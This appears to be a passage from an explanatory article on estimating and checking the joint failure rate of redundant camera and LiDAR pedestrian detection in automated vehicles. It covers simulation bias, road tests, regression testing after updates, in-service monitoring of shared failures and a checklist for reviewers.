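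This estimate keeps the groups separate, so the developer can update it by measuring only w again. Gansch and colleagues' network allows the same kind of update. If all journeys took place in dense traffic instead of 40%, the system would miss about twice as many objects.

Reweighting fails if the cases within a group change. "Heavily occluded" might mean half hidden by a car in one city and almost completely hidden by a delivery van in another, in which case the 40% miss rate no longer applies. Developers could detect this with a small labelled sample from the new district. They should collect it before expanding the service, and concentrate it on the groups that contribute most to the joint rate.

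### Checking the estimate against the whole system

A simulation can be wrong because its components behave unrealistically or because it gives them the wrong mix of inputs. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2022) tested both problems on eight benchmark systems that each failed 1% of the time, counting how often upper bounds on the failure rate calculated from simulations fell below the true 1%. When both the component models and the mix of inputs were perfect, the usual Clopper–Pearson bound was never too low. With perfect models but a biased mix of inputs, it was too low in 67.5% of runs.

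Reeb and colleagues also developed a more cautious bound. It works through the system one component at a time, finding the worst outputs consistent with the measured differences between simulation and reality. With biased inputs, this bound was never too low, but its average ranged from 13% to 93% depending on the system, while the true rate was 1%. They see it as a check to run before expensive road tests, most useful when only one component of an existing system has changed.

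Some tests of the complete system are therefore still necessary. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways to shorten road testing, including redundancy, simulation and scenario tests, and concludes that none can fully replace it.

A system test can refute an estimate even when it is too short to confirm one. The occlusion example predicts 16 joint misses among 5,000 pedestrians, a rate of 0.32%. If a test with pedestrians from separate drives finds 30, the model is almost certainly wrong. If it finds 16, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is still 0.49%. Agreement is even weaker evidence when the predicted rate is very low. A vote that failed 100 times as often as the predicted 11 per million would still have a one-in-three chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

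It therefore helps to compare more than failures. Werling and colleagues suggest repeating a selection of simulated encounters with the actual vehicle so that testers can compare braking points and stopping distances in every run. The test records should keep each component's output alongside the final result. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) points out that separate component and system data sets can't be used to model how errors spread, because nothing links the two.

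Pairing simulated and real drives can also make a small road test more precise. *Sim2Val* (2025) reconstructed real drives in a simulator and used further simulated drives to correct for chance differences in the real sample. With this correction, 138 real drives were enough to estimate the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections as precisely as 807 real drives alone. The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9. However, this result is for an average, and a simulator that reproduces ordinary drives this well may still be wrong about the rare ones in which both sensors fail.

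### After an update and in service

An update that improves one component can make the system worse. Suppose a new camera detector finds 416 of the pedestrians the old one missed in the occlusion example, all of whom the LiDAR had already found. It also misses 20 pedestrians the old one found, and the LiDAR misses them too. The camera's misses fall by 40%, from 996 to 600 per 100,000 pedestrians, but joint misses rise from 320 to 340.

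Only another joint test would show this, so developers need to repeat the test after every model update, even one they expect to be minor. Betschinske and colleagues warn that small changes to a system can shift its behaviour enough to make earlier results unrepresentative. If only the software has changed, developers can rerun it on existing recordings and list every pedestrian that both detectors now miss but at least one previously found. New sensors or mounting positions require new recordings. Some of the test data should also be new each time, because developers gradually adapt their models to any test set they use repeatedly.

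After release, developers should count shared failures separately from those of single components, though they will find only some of the shared ones. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a day under the conditions of the occlusion example, and investigators find a tenth of the joint misses. They should expect to find about 3.2 a day, or 96 in 30 days. Finding 6 in one day would be unremarkable, but finding more than about 125 in 30 days would be a strong sign that either the joint rate had risen or the investigators had become better at finding joint misses. To tell which, they need to estimate the share they find, for instance by fully labelling a random sample of recordings.

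### What a reviewer should ask to see

- **The claim:** the definition of failure, the unit of counting and the operating conditions, with the measured share of each important condition and the date of the measurement.
- **The raw joint counts:** how many demands each combination of components failed on, and how many separate drives they came from. The reviewer should recalculate at least one rate from these counts, which would have exposed the tenfold misprint.
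- **Shared inputs:** everything that reaches more than one channel, such as the speed estimate, lane estimate, clock and calibration. Possenti and colleagues note that combining sensors can't correct a calibration fault unless the system actively monitors calibration.
- **Every remaining assumption of independence:** the test that supports it and the system's failure rate if it is wrong, over a range of ρ.
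- **Predictions made before the tests:** the expected number of joint failures in the held-out data and the whole-system test, next to the number observed.
- **The full uncertainty:** a range that reflects the limited test data and the choice of model as well as the randomness of the simulation.
- **False alarms:** their rate under the same voting rule and detection thresholds as the miss rate.
- **Missing scenarios:** how the developer searched for hazards and how much of the risk budget remains for those nobody has found. Werling and colleagues know of no search method that can claim to be complete.
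- **Versions:** the software and hardware behind each figure, and a joint test of the exact combination the developer intends to release.
- **The plan for service:** how investigators look for shared failures, what share they expect to find, and the count at which the developer will restrict or stop the system.
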